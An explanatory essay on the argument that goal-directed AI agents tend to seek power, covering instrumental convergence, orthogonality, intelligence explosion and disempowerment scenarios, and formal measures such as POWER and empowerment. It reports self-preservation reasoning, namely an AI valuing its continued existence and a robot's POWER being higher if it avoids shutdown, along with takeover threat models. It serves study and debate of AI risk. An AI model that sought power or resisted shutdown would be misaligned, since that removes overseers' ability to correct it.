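# Power as the ability to achieve goals: why AI agents might seek it and what its rapid growth would mean

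## The argument in outline and the ideas it uses

In one line of thought about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), power is an agent's ability to achieve its goals. The word covers that ability whatever its source. A chess program that beats every opponent has power in this sense, and so do a company with a large bank balance and a politician with many allies. Philosophers and computer scientists have built on this idea an argument that advanced AI systems could slip out of human control, perhaps for good. It has five steps:

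1. An agent's power is its ability to achieve its goals.
2. An agent can exchange one source of power for another: intelligence earns money, money buys computing power, and so on.
3. Most goals, however different, give an agent a reason to gain power.
4. AI systems may come to increase their own power, and at a growing rate.
5. If one agent or group far outgrows the rest, the rest can no longer correct it.

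These steps come from different authors, who do not all divide the argument in the same way. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) states nearly the whole argument in a few paragraphs, which present the thesis that AI could improve itself very fast alongside theses about what such an AI would want. Thorstad, a critic of the argument, discusses a version by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). Carlsmith's version has six premises about the years up to 2070: (1) people will become able to build powerful, goal-pursuing AI systems; (2) they will have strong incentives to do so; (3) systems with the intended goals will be much harder to build than misaligned ones (systems with goals that people would not want them to have) that still look attractive to deploy; (4) some misaligned systems will seek power over people; (5) this will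 scale up to the disempowerment of humanity; and (6) that disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith's list, unlike the five steps, covers why anyone would build such a system. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, suggest some reasons: people may not take the danger seriously, competition between companies and between governments rewards speed, and a system might look safe in development and become dangerous only in use.

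### Agents, goals and the exchange of means

In this argument, an agent is anything that acts to bring about a goal. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, admits that it is tricky to say what qualifies and settles for an informal test, by which an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If it ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, making ice cream is one of its goals. The test is loose, since a marble dropped anywhere in a bowl also ends up at the bottom. Yudkowsky gives the example of a friend driving a visitor to the airport in a foreign city. The visitor may not be able to predict any of the turns but can still predict that the car will end up at the airport.

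The argument does not require an agent to be conscious. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) give the example of leading chess programs, which steer towards the outcomes they prefer whether or not they are conscious. Bales and colleagues add that the agent need not be a person or have humanlike beliefs and desires. Groups can also count as agents. Yudkowsky includes well-coordinated ones, and Armstrong is willing to include committees and corporations when they act in an agent-like way.

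Goals can be final or instrumental. Suppose a woman wants to be at her sister's wedding abroad. Being there is a final goal, which she wants for its own sake. Buying a plane ticket is an instrumental goal, which she has only because it helps her get there, and she will drop it if a cousin offers to drive her. Armstrong makes the same point about power, saying that an AI that was accumulating resources would stop if it found a better way to achieve its goals. A final goal for one agent can be instrumental for another. People mostly seem to value their own survival for its own sake. Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that an artificial agent need not, but that it may still have a reason to stay in existence, because it can then do more to achieve its goal.

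The wedding guest also shows how one source of power can be exchanged for another. She can fly if she has money, ride with the cousin if she has allies, or, if she has neither, use the timetables to find a chain of cheap buses that nobody else would have spotted. Finding the buses relies on her skill (how well she chooses), and the other two routes rely on her position (what her situation lets her bring about). Money, allies or skill can each get her to the wedding, so one can substitute for another. The second step also requires that an agent be able to *turn* one into another, as she would if she charged other travellers for planning their routes and bought a plane ticket with the money. She would need a customer and an airline to do this, so the exchange depends on the surroundings as well as on the agent.

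Money serves other people's goals just as well. If one neighbour wants to learn the cello and another wants to restore a motorbike, both could use a thousand euros. The thesis of instrumental convergence generalises from such cases. It holds that some instrumental goals serve a wide range of final goals, so many agents are likely to pursue them. Bales and colleagues give the example of an AI system whose goal is to prove mathematical theorems. It could spend money on research assistants or on computers to search for proofs. They also note that an agent whose goal is to do nothing has little use for money, so the thesis covers a wide variety of goals but not all of them.

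### Utility, lotteries and expected utility

To say how well an agent is placed to achieve its goals, theorists need a way to grade outcomes and account for chance. They grade outcomes by utility, a number for how much the agent itself wants an outcome. Utility need not track money or pleasure. Suppose the wedding guest assigns a utility of 100 to arriving rested, 90 to arriving tired and 0 to missing the ceremony.

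A lottery, in the technical sense, is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. No tickets or prizes need come into it. A cheap flight with a tight connection is a lottery if it offers an 80 per cent chance of arriving rested and a 20 per cent chance of missing everything. The expected utility of a lottery *L* with outcomes *o*₁ to *o*ₙ and probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ is the probability-weighted sum

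EU(*L*) = *p*₁*u*(*o*₁) + *p*₂*u*(*o*₂) + … + *p*ₙ*u*(*o*ₙ).

The cheap flight has an expected utility of 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80. A night coach, which is certain to get her there but will leave her tired, has an expected utility of 90. An expected-utility maximiser, an agent that always picks the option with the highest expected utility, takes the coach.

If she then gets enough money for a direct flight, which has a 98 per cent chance of getting her there rested and a 2 per cent chance of failing altogether, her best option is worth 98 instead of 90. She wants the same things as before but can expect to do better at getting them, and in this argument that kind of change is a gain in power. An extra option can never lower the value of her best one if merely having it does her no harm, since she can ignore it.

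Armstrong describes the classical rational agent as one that maximises a utility function. He points out that many real and proposed agents, including neural networks and human beings, are not built that way.

### Choices that shape later choices

Unlike the wedding guest, who chooses once, many agents choose repeatedly, and each choice affects what they can do next. A Markov decision process models this situation, and a robot vacuum cleaner can illustrate its parts.

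At any minute the cleaner is in one of four *states*: cleaning on a full charge, cleaning on its reserve, docked, or flat. In each state it has certain *actions*. From a full charge it can go back to the dock or carry on into the reserve. From the dock it can start again with a full charge. From the reserve it goes flat whatever it does, and once flat it stays flat. Each state carries a *reward*, here 1 for a minute of cleaning and 0 for a minute in the dock or with a dead battery. Finally, a *discount rate* γ, a number between 0 and 1, fixes how much later rewards count: a reward one minute away counts γ times as much as a reward now, a reward two minutes away γ² times as much. A run through the states *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on therefore has the value

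*R*(*s*₀) + γ*R*(*s*₁) + γ²*R*(*s*₂) + …

A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state, and an optimal policy is one with the highest value. Starting from a full charge, the cleaner has two policies worth comparing.

| Policy | Rewards, minute by minute | Value at γ = 0.9 | Value at γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to the dock each time | 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, … | 5.26 | 1.33 |
| Carry on into the reserve | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, … | 1.90 | 1.50 |

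A patient cleaning robot docks to recharge, while an impatient one keeps going until its battery is flat. Docking earns no reward itself, but it can be worthwhile because a charged robot still has things it can do, whereas one with a flat battery has none.

In the general model, an action can lead to several next states, each with its own probability, so the values are expected values. "Markov" refers to the simplifying assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and the chosen action, not on how the agent reached that state.

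Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, use this model because it separates the environment from the goal. They hold the states and actions fixed, vary the rewards, and ask which actions are optimal for most of the possible rewards. They define POWER as a normalised average of what an optimal agent could obtain from a state across many goals. On their view, a physically restrained person has little power because most goals are harder to pursue under restraint.

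### Growth and correction

The fourth step concerns how fast AI could improve. At 5 per cent compound interest, a savings balance doubles about every 14 years. If the bank instead doubled the interest rate whenever the balance doubled, the first doubling would still take 14 years, but the second would take about seven and the third less than four. An intelligence explosion would resemble the second account, because AI systems would be improving AI, and each improvement would speed up the next. In Yudkowsky's version of the thesis, an AI could grow in capability this way on a timescale that seems fast to people. The step therefore requires each gain in ability to contribute enough to further gains.

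The fifth step requires one agent to be far more powerful than everyone else. A poker player who holds nearly all the chips can lose many hands and stay in the game, while the others may be out after one bad hand and can't bet enough to hurt her. Muehlhauser and Helm report that many researchers have argued that a self-improving AI could similarly become so much more powerful than people that they could not stop it from achieving its goals. The people who control a superintelligent system could also use it to take over, a risk that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists alongside takeover by AI itself.

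At this point the argument also moves from power to power over others, the ability to determine what other agents do or can get. Someone who learns to cook gains power without anyone else losing any, while the poker player wins her chips from the other players.

### The orthogonality thesis

The five steps do not specify what a powerful agent would want. If great intelligence brought good values with it, an agent that people could not correct might not need correction, and the outcome could be good. Those who find the argument alarming rely on what Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The name comes from his picture of intelligence and final goals as two axes at right angles, with a possible agent at more or less every point.

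Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A car's navigation system is equally good at finding the quickest route to a hospital and to a bank that the driver intends to rob. Bostrom also borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still plan very skilfully around this indifference. Similarly, a very capable AI might care only about calculating the decimals of pi.

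Yudkowsky argues for the thesis by describing how to build an example. Suppose a system can answer the purely factual question of how many paperclips each action would lead to. If its motors then carry out whichever action scores highest, the system is an agent that seeks paperclips. The better it answers the question, the more effective an agent it is, and it never needs to care about anything else.

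Bostrom mentions some exceptions to the thesis. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory for complex motives, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong goes further, saying that the thesis is false if taken literally. He sets aside goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals so complex that they would cripple the agent, such as one that took five planets' worth of material to write down. He then defends the claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any of the remaining goals. He argues that anyone who denies this must hold that for some goal there can be no efficient real-world algorithm, and that a human society with huge resources and a million years would fail to design one.

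In a 2021 objection that Bales and colleagues discuss, Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon accept that the thesis might hold if intelligence means skill at choosing means to a goal. But they argue that a machine would threaten humanity only if it had a richer kind of intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on its goals and revise them, and that such a machine would not keep just any goal it started with. Bales and colleagues answer that there are historical examples of people who threatened large parts of humanity without reflecting on their goals in this way.

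The thesis is about which agents are possible, not how likely each one is. Armstrong expects the builders of the first advanced systems to aim for a small subset of the possible goals. He thinks the thesis is mainly a warning to them that high intelligence will not guarantee good goals.

### A short history

The oldest part of the argument is the claim about growth. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned that a machine far better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. He opened the paper by declaring that human survival depended on building one early. The best-known account of the link between intelligence and goals is Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which identified what experts' definitions of intelligence had in common and expressed it mathematically. Informally, it says that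 intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Stephen Omohundro argued in two 2008 papers that advanced AI systems of almost any design would show certain "basic drives". In 2012 Bostrom restated the underlying idea as the instrumental convergence thesis and paired it with orthogonality. The same year, Muehlhauser and Salamon used Legg and Hutter's definition in a survey of the case for an intelligence explosion and suggested calling it the "optimization power" concept of intelligence. Turner and colleagues then formalised the claim about power-seeking mathematically in a paper that first appeared in 2019, though later authors usually cite the 2021 version. Since 2023 philosophers have examined the argument more sceptically. Thorstad maintains that the leading defences of instrumental convergence fail to establish a version strong enough to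 support the prediction of catastrophe. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but thinks it may predict little about an agent whose final goals are unknown unless that agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

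## Why the ability to achieve goals is taken as the measure of power

The idea that power is the ability to get what one wants is much older than AI. In chapter 10 of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes defined a man's power as his "present means, to obtain some future apparent good". Because the means are present, a person has power before using it, so a merchant with a full purse is powerful even on a day when he buys nothing. The good need only seem good to the person pursuing it, so a man who can spend a fortune on revenge has as much power as one who can spend the same fortune on a hospital.

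Hobbes divided power into natural and instrumental. Natural power consists of outstanding faculties of body or mind, such as strength, prudence and eloquence. Instrumental power consists of things acquired through natural power or luck that help people acquire more, such as riches, reputation and friends. Hobbes counted all of these as power because of their use, though they have little else in common. He also thought that power grows as it goes along, like a heavy body that moves faster the further it travels. His division differs from the one between skill and position, because his natural power includes some of both. Prudence is a skill, but bodily strength is part of a person's position, since it gives her more options without helping her choose among them.

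Bertrand Russell, in *Power* (1938), defined power as the production of intended effects. The word "intended" matters, because a walker who drops a cigarette and burns down a forest has had a large effect without showing any power. Taken literally, Russell's definition leaves out means that nobody has used yet. Writers on AI are closer to Hobbes, since they describe power as an ability, which someone can have without using it.

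Russell also said that if two people have similar desires, and one achieves everything the other does and more, that person has more power. But suppose two artists both want to paint good pictures and become rich, and one only paints good pictures while the other only becomes rich. Russell saw no way to say which of them has more power, though he thought we could still say roughly that someone who achieves many intended effects has more power than someone who achieves few. Tarsney recently found the same difficulty, proving that no notion of power that is useful for most goals can rank all the options an agent might face.

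### From intelligence to power

AI researchers reached a similar idea by trying to define intelligence. Legg and Hutter began from the complaint that nobody really knows what intelligence is, which they thought was a particular problem for machines very unlike people. Legg had collected 71 definitions. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Yudkowsky dismissed the 53 from dictionaries and psychologists as "mere black boxes containing human parts", but found the 18 from AI researchers more useful. One of these, from Ray Kurzweil, defines intelligence as the ability to make the best use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals. Another, from Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, defines it as the power to quickly find an adequate solution in what appears beforehand to be an immense space of possibilities. Neither these definitions nor Legg and Hutter's own mention consciousness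 or anything unique to humans.

Muehlhauser and Salamon named this concept "optimization power". In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) explain why they prefer to avoid the word "intelligence". People associate intelligence with being clever, self-confident and socially competent, and tend not to associate it with dishonesty or apathy. Because they like intelligence, they assume that anyone who has it has other good qualities too. AI researchers can make the same mistake. J. Storrs Hall, for example, suggested that machines may be more moral than people, partly because criminality in humans is correlated with low IQ. Muehlhauser and Helm reply that machine intelligence has little to do with IQ, or with the human brains and societies that might explain Hall's correlation.

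They therefore use the term "machine superoptimizer" for a system that is very capable of achieving its goals, whatever they are, in a wide variety of environments. The name doesn't imply that the system is honest or modest, or that it would be persuaded by a moral argument.

Armstrong would prefer the term "efficiency" and keeps "intelligence" only because it is well established. He cares whether an agent can achieve its goals in general situations, not whether its inner process fits anyone's definition of intelligence. He defines levels of AI only by performance. A human-level AI can do any task at least as well as an average person, from writing ironic limericks to debating the role of religion in politics. A superhuman AI would beat the best person at all or almost all tasks, and his examples include running companies and motivating employees. So his measure of intelligence already includes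 some ability to get other people to do things.

Legg made the connection with power explicit in 2008. He responded to Lord Acton's saying that absolute power corrupts absolutely by arguing that power is neither good nor evil in itself but amplifies intention. He thought a superintelligent machine would come close to absolute power, if anything ever does, because by definition it could achieve a vast range of goals in a wide range of environments.

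An agent can be superintelligent by Legg's definition and still have hardly any power. The definition is about how well an agent does across many environments, and an agent could do well in nearly all of them but be stuck in one where it can achieve very little. A commenter on one of Yudkowsky's posts described such a case, in which a vastly intelligent AI runs on a disk with sensors and a power supply, but has no internet connection, no robot arm and nobody to talk to. It can only think about what it would do if it could act.

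### The argument for ignoring the source

The main reason to combine things as different as money, friends and cleverness in one measure of power is that they are interchangeable when predicting who will get their way. Suppose two developers want the same plot of land, one for a school and the other for a car park. To predict which of them will build, a neighbour has to find out how much each can bid, whether either can influence the mayor, and whether either is likely to spot a useful clause in the planning rules. Once she knows how much difference these things make, it doesn't help her to learn that one developer inherited the money and the other earned it. It also doesn't help to learn that one of them is a computer program, or whether that program is conscious, unless this changes what the developer can bring about.

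Yudkowsky's account of power is also meant for making predictions. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), he writes that if he thinks someone is a powerful intelligence and knows something about their preferences, he will predict that events will turn out well by those preferences. He sees no point in saying that a coin that always lands heads wants to land heads, because "it always lands heads" predicts just as much and assumes less. Talk of goals and power is useful in cases like the drive to the airport, where the passenger can predict the destination but not the turns.

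This condition also prevents a misuse of the measure. Someone could flip a coin thirty times and claim that a powerful mind had wanted exactly the resulting sequence. By this method, any outcome would show great power. Yudkowsky's answer is to treat evidence as limited. An observer who doesn't know an agent's preferences has to use some of the evidence to work out what the agent wants and some more to work out how powerful it is. From those two conclusions, the observer must then be able to predict enough of the remaining evidence to justify assuming there was an agent at all. The coin example fails this test because supposing that a mind wanted the first thirty flips doesn't help predict the next thirty.

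We can ignore the source of power for this question, but not for every question about power. Suppose the neighbour wants to *stop* the car park. She now needs to know where the developer's power comes from, because a court can freeze a bank account and a mayor can change sides, but nobody can take away the developer's skill at reading planning rules. Two agents may therefore be equally powerful today even though one would be far easier to disarm. The source also matters for longer-term forecasts, since money runs out as its owner spends it, whereas using a skill doesn't usually deplete it. The first step of the argument about AI can leave out the source, but anyone who asks how fast an AI's power could grow, or whether people could take that power back, has to consider where it comes from.

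### Power and power over others

In politics, a powerful person is usually someone who can make other people do things. Writers on AI define power as the ability to achieve goals, which may seem to miss this and count the wrong people as powerful. A hermit who wants only a dry cave, and has one, has achieved all her goals, but it would be absurd to call her more powerful than a president who wants to reform the health service and fails.

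The definition does not have this consequence if power means the ability to achieve a range of goals. The hermit could do very little if she wanted something other than a cave, while the president could easily get a cave. An agent's satisfaction depends partly on how little it wants, and wanting less should not make an agent count as more powerful. For the same reason, Turner and colleagues average over many possible goals when they define POWER.

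A critic might still object that power is essentially a relation between people. Hobbes sometimes thought so. In *The Elements of Law* (1640), he argued that because one man's power hinders the effects of another's, power is simply the excess of the one over the other. Russell distinguished power over human beings from power over dead matter and non-human life. He was mainly interested in the former, but he held that the growth of power over matter brought by science was the chief cause of change in the modern world. I think this is a good reason to start with the wider notion of power.

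A candidate needs power over other people to win an election, but a doctor may need only penicillin to cure an infection. A definition of power that covered only relations between people would leave out what penicillin enables the doctor to do.

The critic has a point, because an agent can gain power in the wide sense without anyone else losing any. An argument that starts from this definition therefore needs a further premise to conclude that people would lose control of their future. Tarsney states that premise separately and mentions several grounds for it. A very capable AI that sought power might succeed, and its success might disempower humanity, which could be a catastrophe in itself. Its final goals might be catastrophic for people once it could achieve them. Or the best means of gaining power might include killing or enslaving people so that they could not threaten it later. Whether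 one agent's gain is another's loss depends on what they are competing for.

### Intelligence and wealth

Yudkowsky's 2008 post, *Measuring Optimization Power*, also drew an objection from the economist Robin Hanson. He commented that it was not yet clear how intelligence, on this account, differed from wealth and power, which also let people achieve goals that looked unlikely beforehand. Another commenter gave the example of a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He can now bring about far more of what he wants than Einstein can, but nobody would call him more intelligent.

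One reader replied to Hanson that wealth is just a way of "outsourcing intelligence", since someone who buys a phone benefits from the skill of the engineers who designed it. This is plausible for phones but less so for farmland or oil, which would be valuable to their owner even if nobody clever had worked on them.

Yudkowsky gave his own answer the next day, in *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* (2008). He proposed measuring intelligence as optimization power divided by the resources needed, or by the amount of earlier optimization that went into making the system. Muehlhauser and Salamon adopt the first version. They imagine two agents that are equally able to shape the world to their preferences, although one needs much more computing time. The two have the same optimization power, but the one that needs less time seems more intelligent. The village idiot likewise gets his results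 only by spending a fortune. The divisor has to be the resources that a task *requires* of the agent, not everything the agent owns, because otherwise a gift of a million euros would lower the recipient's measured intelligence.

A measure of power needs no such correction, because it should count the bank account. The village idiot with the password is more powerful than Einstein. Hanson's objection therefore applies to a definition of intelligence but not to the definition of power. It is still a problem for anyone who defines both in the same words and then treats claims about one as claims about the other.

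In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recalls defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. The person he was talking to asked whether Donald Trump was then the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel adds that, by this definition, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. He concludes that he had basically defined intelligence as power. He thinks power in the real world comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to collaborate, and less from strategic brilliance.

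Legg and Hutter can reply to the Stalin example that their definition requires success in a wide range of *environments*, and Stalin succeeded in one. Without his party and his police, he might have achieved much less, whereas someone who could work their way up from almost any starting point would score higher. But this means that a high score doesn't show how powerful an agent is in the position it actually occupies. An AI system could become much better at coding, and at many other things, without a matching gain in authority or trust. Patel grants that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has. But he thinks AI systems are now becoming smarter by getting better at specific, economically valuable tasks, and that this kind of improvement is not strongly correlated with power. Whether enough skill would let a system acquire the authority it lacks is an empirical question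 that can't be settled by definition.

### Is it true by definition that power is useful?

In a passage that Tarsney quotes, Carlsmith writes that power is extremely useful for accomplishing objectives and that "it is so almost by definition". This invites the objection that the claim is empty. If power is the ability to achieve goals, then saying that power helps agents achieve their goals is like saying that effective medicines work, and it is hard to see how such a remark could predict anything about AI.

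The objection is correct if "power" means the ability to achieve the agent's own particular goals. Suppose a collector wants only a certain stamp, which is locked in a safe and which the owner will not sell at any price. She can have either the key to the safe or ten thousand euros. The key gives her more power in this sense because it helps her get the stamp, and it is trivial that she has reason to choose it. If "power" instead means the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, the money gives her more power, but she has reason to turn it down. The claim that agents have reason to seek power is then informative, but it is false in her case. The argument about AI needs the wide sense because its proponents want to predict what an agent will do without knowing what it wants.

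Philosophers disagree about the informative claim. Tarsney reports that J. Dmitri Gallow argued in 2024 that there are some convergent instrumental goals but did not think power-seeking was one of them. Gallow's position would make no sense if power were useful simply by definition. Tarsney, who accepts part of the claim, regards staying alive, gaining resources, gathering information and improving one's own thinking as ways of having or gaining power. But it takes some knowledge of the world to say when they are, since money, for example, is useless to a castaway on an empty island.

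Even a simple version of the claim can help estimate how much risk an agent would run for power, which the definition alone cannot. Tarsney represents ignorance about an agent's final goals by a randomly generated utility function, with no outcome favoured in advance. In a similar toy example, an agent is about to receive one of five possible outcomes but can gamble instead. With probability *p* it wins and may choose any of the five, and otherwise it gets nothing, which has a utility of 0. An observer who knows nothing about the agent's goals treats the utilities of the five outcomes as independent random numbers, spread evenly between 0 and 1.

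There is a one-in-five chance that the agent is already about to get its favourite outcome, in which case it has no reason to gamble. Otherwise, the outcome it is about to get is equally likely to be worth any fraction of its favourite, and the agent should gamble if that fraction is below *p*. The probability that it gambles is therefore

4/5 × *p*.

With five possible outcomes and a 90 per cent chance of winning, 72 per cent of the possible agents will risk ending up with nothing in order to have a free choice. If the chance of winning is 50 per cent, only 40 per cent will. With a hundred possible outcomes, the figures rise to about 89 and just under 50 per cent. These figures depend on the assumptions that utilities are spread evenly and that losing is as bad as any outcome can be for every agent. They don't predict how any real AI system would behave, because developers do not choose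 a system's goals at random.

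## How the ability to achieve goals is measured formally

Suppose a delivery robot stands at a fork in a corridor. If it goes left, staff switch it off for good. If it goes right, it enters a room with three exits, each leading to a different place where it will stay forever. It therefore has four possible final states, shutdown and the three places beyond the room. The robot seems to have more power in the room than after shutdown, and a formal measure should quantify the difference.

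Researchers have proposed at least four ways to quantify the ability to achieve goals. The methods differ in what they hold fixed and what they vary, so they produce quite different results for the robot.

### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter hold the agent fixed and vary its surroundings. They define the universal intelligence of an agent as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), with one term for every environment μ in the set E.

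The agent π is a rule that gives the probability of each action, given everything that has happened so far. An environment μ is a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward the agent receives in return. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. E contains every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

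There are infinitely many environments, so Legg and Hutter cannot give them all the same weight. They give simpler ones more weight, halving it for each extra bit in the shortest program that describes the environment. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe gets 1/1,024 of the weight. They justify this with Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10, although there is a polynomial that fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well in simple environments, which count more toward its score.

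By this measure, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores below a very basic program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards, because the basic program can learn something almost anywhere and Deep Blue can only play chess. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment it might be in and every way the future might go. Legg and Hutter are unsure how well a human would do, because much of the human brain is specialised for human senses.

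The main defect is that nobody can calculate the score, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Hutter accept this and compare their definition with the mathematical definition of a random sequence. Nobody can fully check whether a sequence meets that definition either, but it still defines the property that randomness tests are meant to detect.

The score also depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer on which the programs run. Legg and Hutter argue that this matters little, because any universal machine can imitate any other using a translation program. Changing machines therefore adds at most the length of that program to K, and for reasonable machines the length is small. But K is an exponent in the formula, so a small change in K can greatly change an environment's weight. Suppose someone alters an ordinary machine so that the one-digit program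 "1" describes chess and every other program gets an extra 0 at the front. Chess would have a weight of one half, every other environment would have half its old weight, and Deep Blue could easily score higher than the basic program. Legg and Hutter could reply that this machine is not reasonable, but they would then need to say what makes a machine reasonable.

For the robot, the fork with a particular set of rewards is one environment in the sum, and its situation after shutdown is another. Its universal intelligence is the same in both. The environments also supply the goals, as rewards, so the formula does not account for an agent with its own final goal.

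### Bits of optimization

Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power applies to a single result. In *Measuring Optimization Power* he takes an agent's ranking of the possible outcomes and works out how small a target it has hit. If there are *N* possible outcomes, and *n* of them are at least as good by the agent's own ranking as the one it reached, it has shown

log₂(*N* / *n*) bits of optimization.

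The logarithm is the number of times one would have to halve the set of outcomes to get down to the target. A one-in-a-million result is about 20 bits, and a one-in-a-trillion result is about 40.

If the robot gets its favourite of the four permanent states, then *N* is 4 and *n* is 1, so it scores 2 bits. Its second choice would score 1 bit, its third about 0.4 and its last 0. A robot that ended up in one of the four at random would average about 0.85 bits, so one good result may be luck. To get around this, Yudkowsky suggests rating the plan instead of the outcome, which an observer can do if they know the agent's utility function and the probable consequences of its plans. The observer asks how few of all the possible plans have an expected utility at least as high.

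The measure's weak point is that it depends on how outcomes are counted. If an engineer counts a robot facing the wall after shutdown and one facing the door as different outcomes, there are five outcomes instead of four. A robot that reaches its favourite place beyond the room then scores 2.3 bits instead of 2 for the same behaviour. Yudkowsky allows outcomes to be weighted instead of counted, for example by how probable each would have been without any steering, but this changes the scores again. A robot that turned at random would end in shutdown half the time and in each of the other three places one time in six. With these probabilities, a robot that wants to be shut down and is shut down scores 1 bit, while one that reaches its favourite place beyond the room scores 2.6.

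A commenter on the post objected that the figure seemed to depend more on the size of the problem space than on anything else, and that it ignored how many attempts the agent had needed. Another argued that if any optimizer that might be present would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence against there being one, even though chance would produce a result that good only about one time in a thousand. Yudkowsky doesn't expect anyone to calculate exact figures for most real problems, and regards the measure as a standard for cruder methods to approximate.

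### POWER

Turner and colleagues average over goals instead of environments. The POWER of a state *s* in a Markov decision process is

POWER(*s*, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

Here γ is the discount rate and *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* under one particular goal. *V*\*(*s*) is the highest value any policy could achieve for that goal, starting from *s*. E is the average over a probability distribution of goals, each represented by an assignment of rewards to states. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent gets that reward whatever it does next. The later steps have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which sum to γ/(1 − γ), so multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average reward per step.

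To apply this to the robot, suppose that each state's reward is an independent random number, spread evenly between 0 and 1. After shutdown the robot gets the same reward *x* at every later step, so *V*\* − *R* is *x* × γ/(1 − γ), and the factor in front reduces this to *x*. The average of *x* is 1/2, so the POWER of shutdown is 1/2. In the room, a robot that acts optimally goes to whichever of the three places has the highest reward and stays there. The highest of *k* random numbers averages *k*/(*k* + 1), so the POWER of the room is 3/4. The discount rate cancels out in both cases, but not at the fork. There, as γ approaches 1, the robot is in effect choosing the best of all four permanent states, and POWER approaches 4/5.

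POWER depends on which goals go into the average. If every goal in the distribution gives a reward of 1 for shutdown and 0 for everything else, shutdown has a POWER of 1 and the room has a POWER of 0. Turner and colleagues note this, and their theorems compare states across many distributions at once. POWER also depends on how the modeller divides up the states. If she models one of the places beyond the room as two places with separate rewards, the room's POWER rises from 3/4 to 4/5, even though the building is the same. For any distribution, POWER gives a complete ranking of the states, and Tarsney proves that there is a limit to how well any such ranking can predict what agents will choose.

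### Empowerment

The fourth measure does without goals. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, were looking for a quantity that might guide the behaviour of living things before they have any more specific drives. They noticed that sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's rank in its group and the money in a person's bank account all tell us about the same thing, namely how many options the organism has. Their proposal, which they call empowerment, is

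max I(*A*; *S*), taken over all probability distributions *p*(*a*).

*A* is a sequence of *n* actions, *S* is what the agent's sensors register after the last action, and *p*(*a*) is the probability that the agent tries sequence *a*. The mutual information I(*A*; *S*) is the average number of bits someone would learn about the actions by reading the sensors. Engineers call the maximum of I(*A*; *S*) over all choices of *p*(*a*) the channel capacity. A telephone line has a high capacity if the person at the far end can tell many different messages apart. Similarly, an agent has high empowerment if someone reading its sensors afterward could tell many of its possible action sequences apart.

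If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of sensor states the agent can reach. In the room the robot can reach three, so its empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. After shutdown it can reach only one, so its empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) notes that, in general, empowerment is zero wherever every action leads to the same next state. If the robot's wheels slipped so badly that it left the room by a random exit whatever it did, its empowerment would also be 0, even though it could arrive at any of three places, because its actions would not affect which one it reached.

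| Position | POWER | Empowerment, one step ahead | Empowerment, two steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 1/2 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Room | 3/4 | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits |
| Fork | nearly 4/5 for a very patient robot | 1 bit | 2 bits |

The main defect of empowerment, as the fork shows, is that someone has to choose how many steps to look ahead. The fork has lower empowerment than the room when looking one step ahead but higher when looking two steps ahead. Turner and colleagues point out that empowerment may not even settle on a value as the number of steps grows. For example, suppose a shuttle can go from its depot to either of two stations but must then come back. The depot's empowerment is 1 bit for any odd number of trips, because the shuttle could be at either station, and 0 for any even number, because it must be back at the depot. By contrast, with random rewards as before, the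 depot's POWER settles at 7/12 as the discount rate approaches 1.

Empowerment can also miss choices that an agent makes along the way. Suppose a traveller can stop at either of two cafés and then sleep at either of two hotels. In one valley each café leads to a different hotel, while in another she can reach both hotels from either café. She has 1 bit of empowerment in both valleys, whether we count the places she can reach by lunch or by bedtime. But only in the second valley can she be sure of having both her favourite café and her favourite hotel. Turner and colleagues use a case with this structure to argue that POWER better measures control over the future, although they accept that measuring empowerment over whole journeys could fix the problem.

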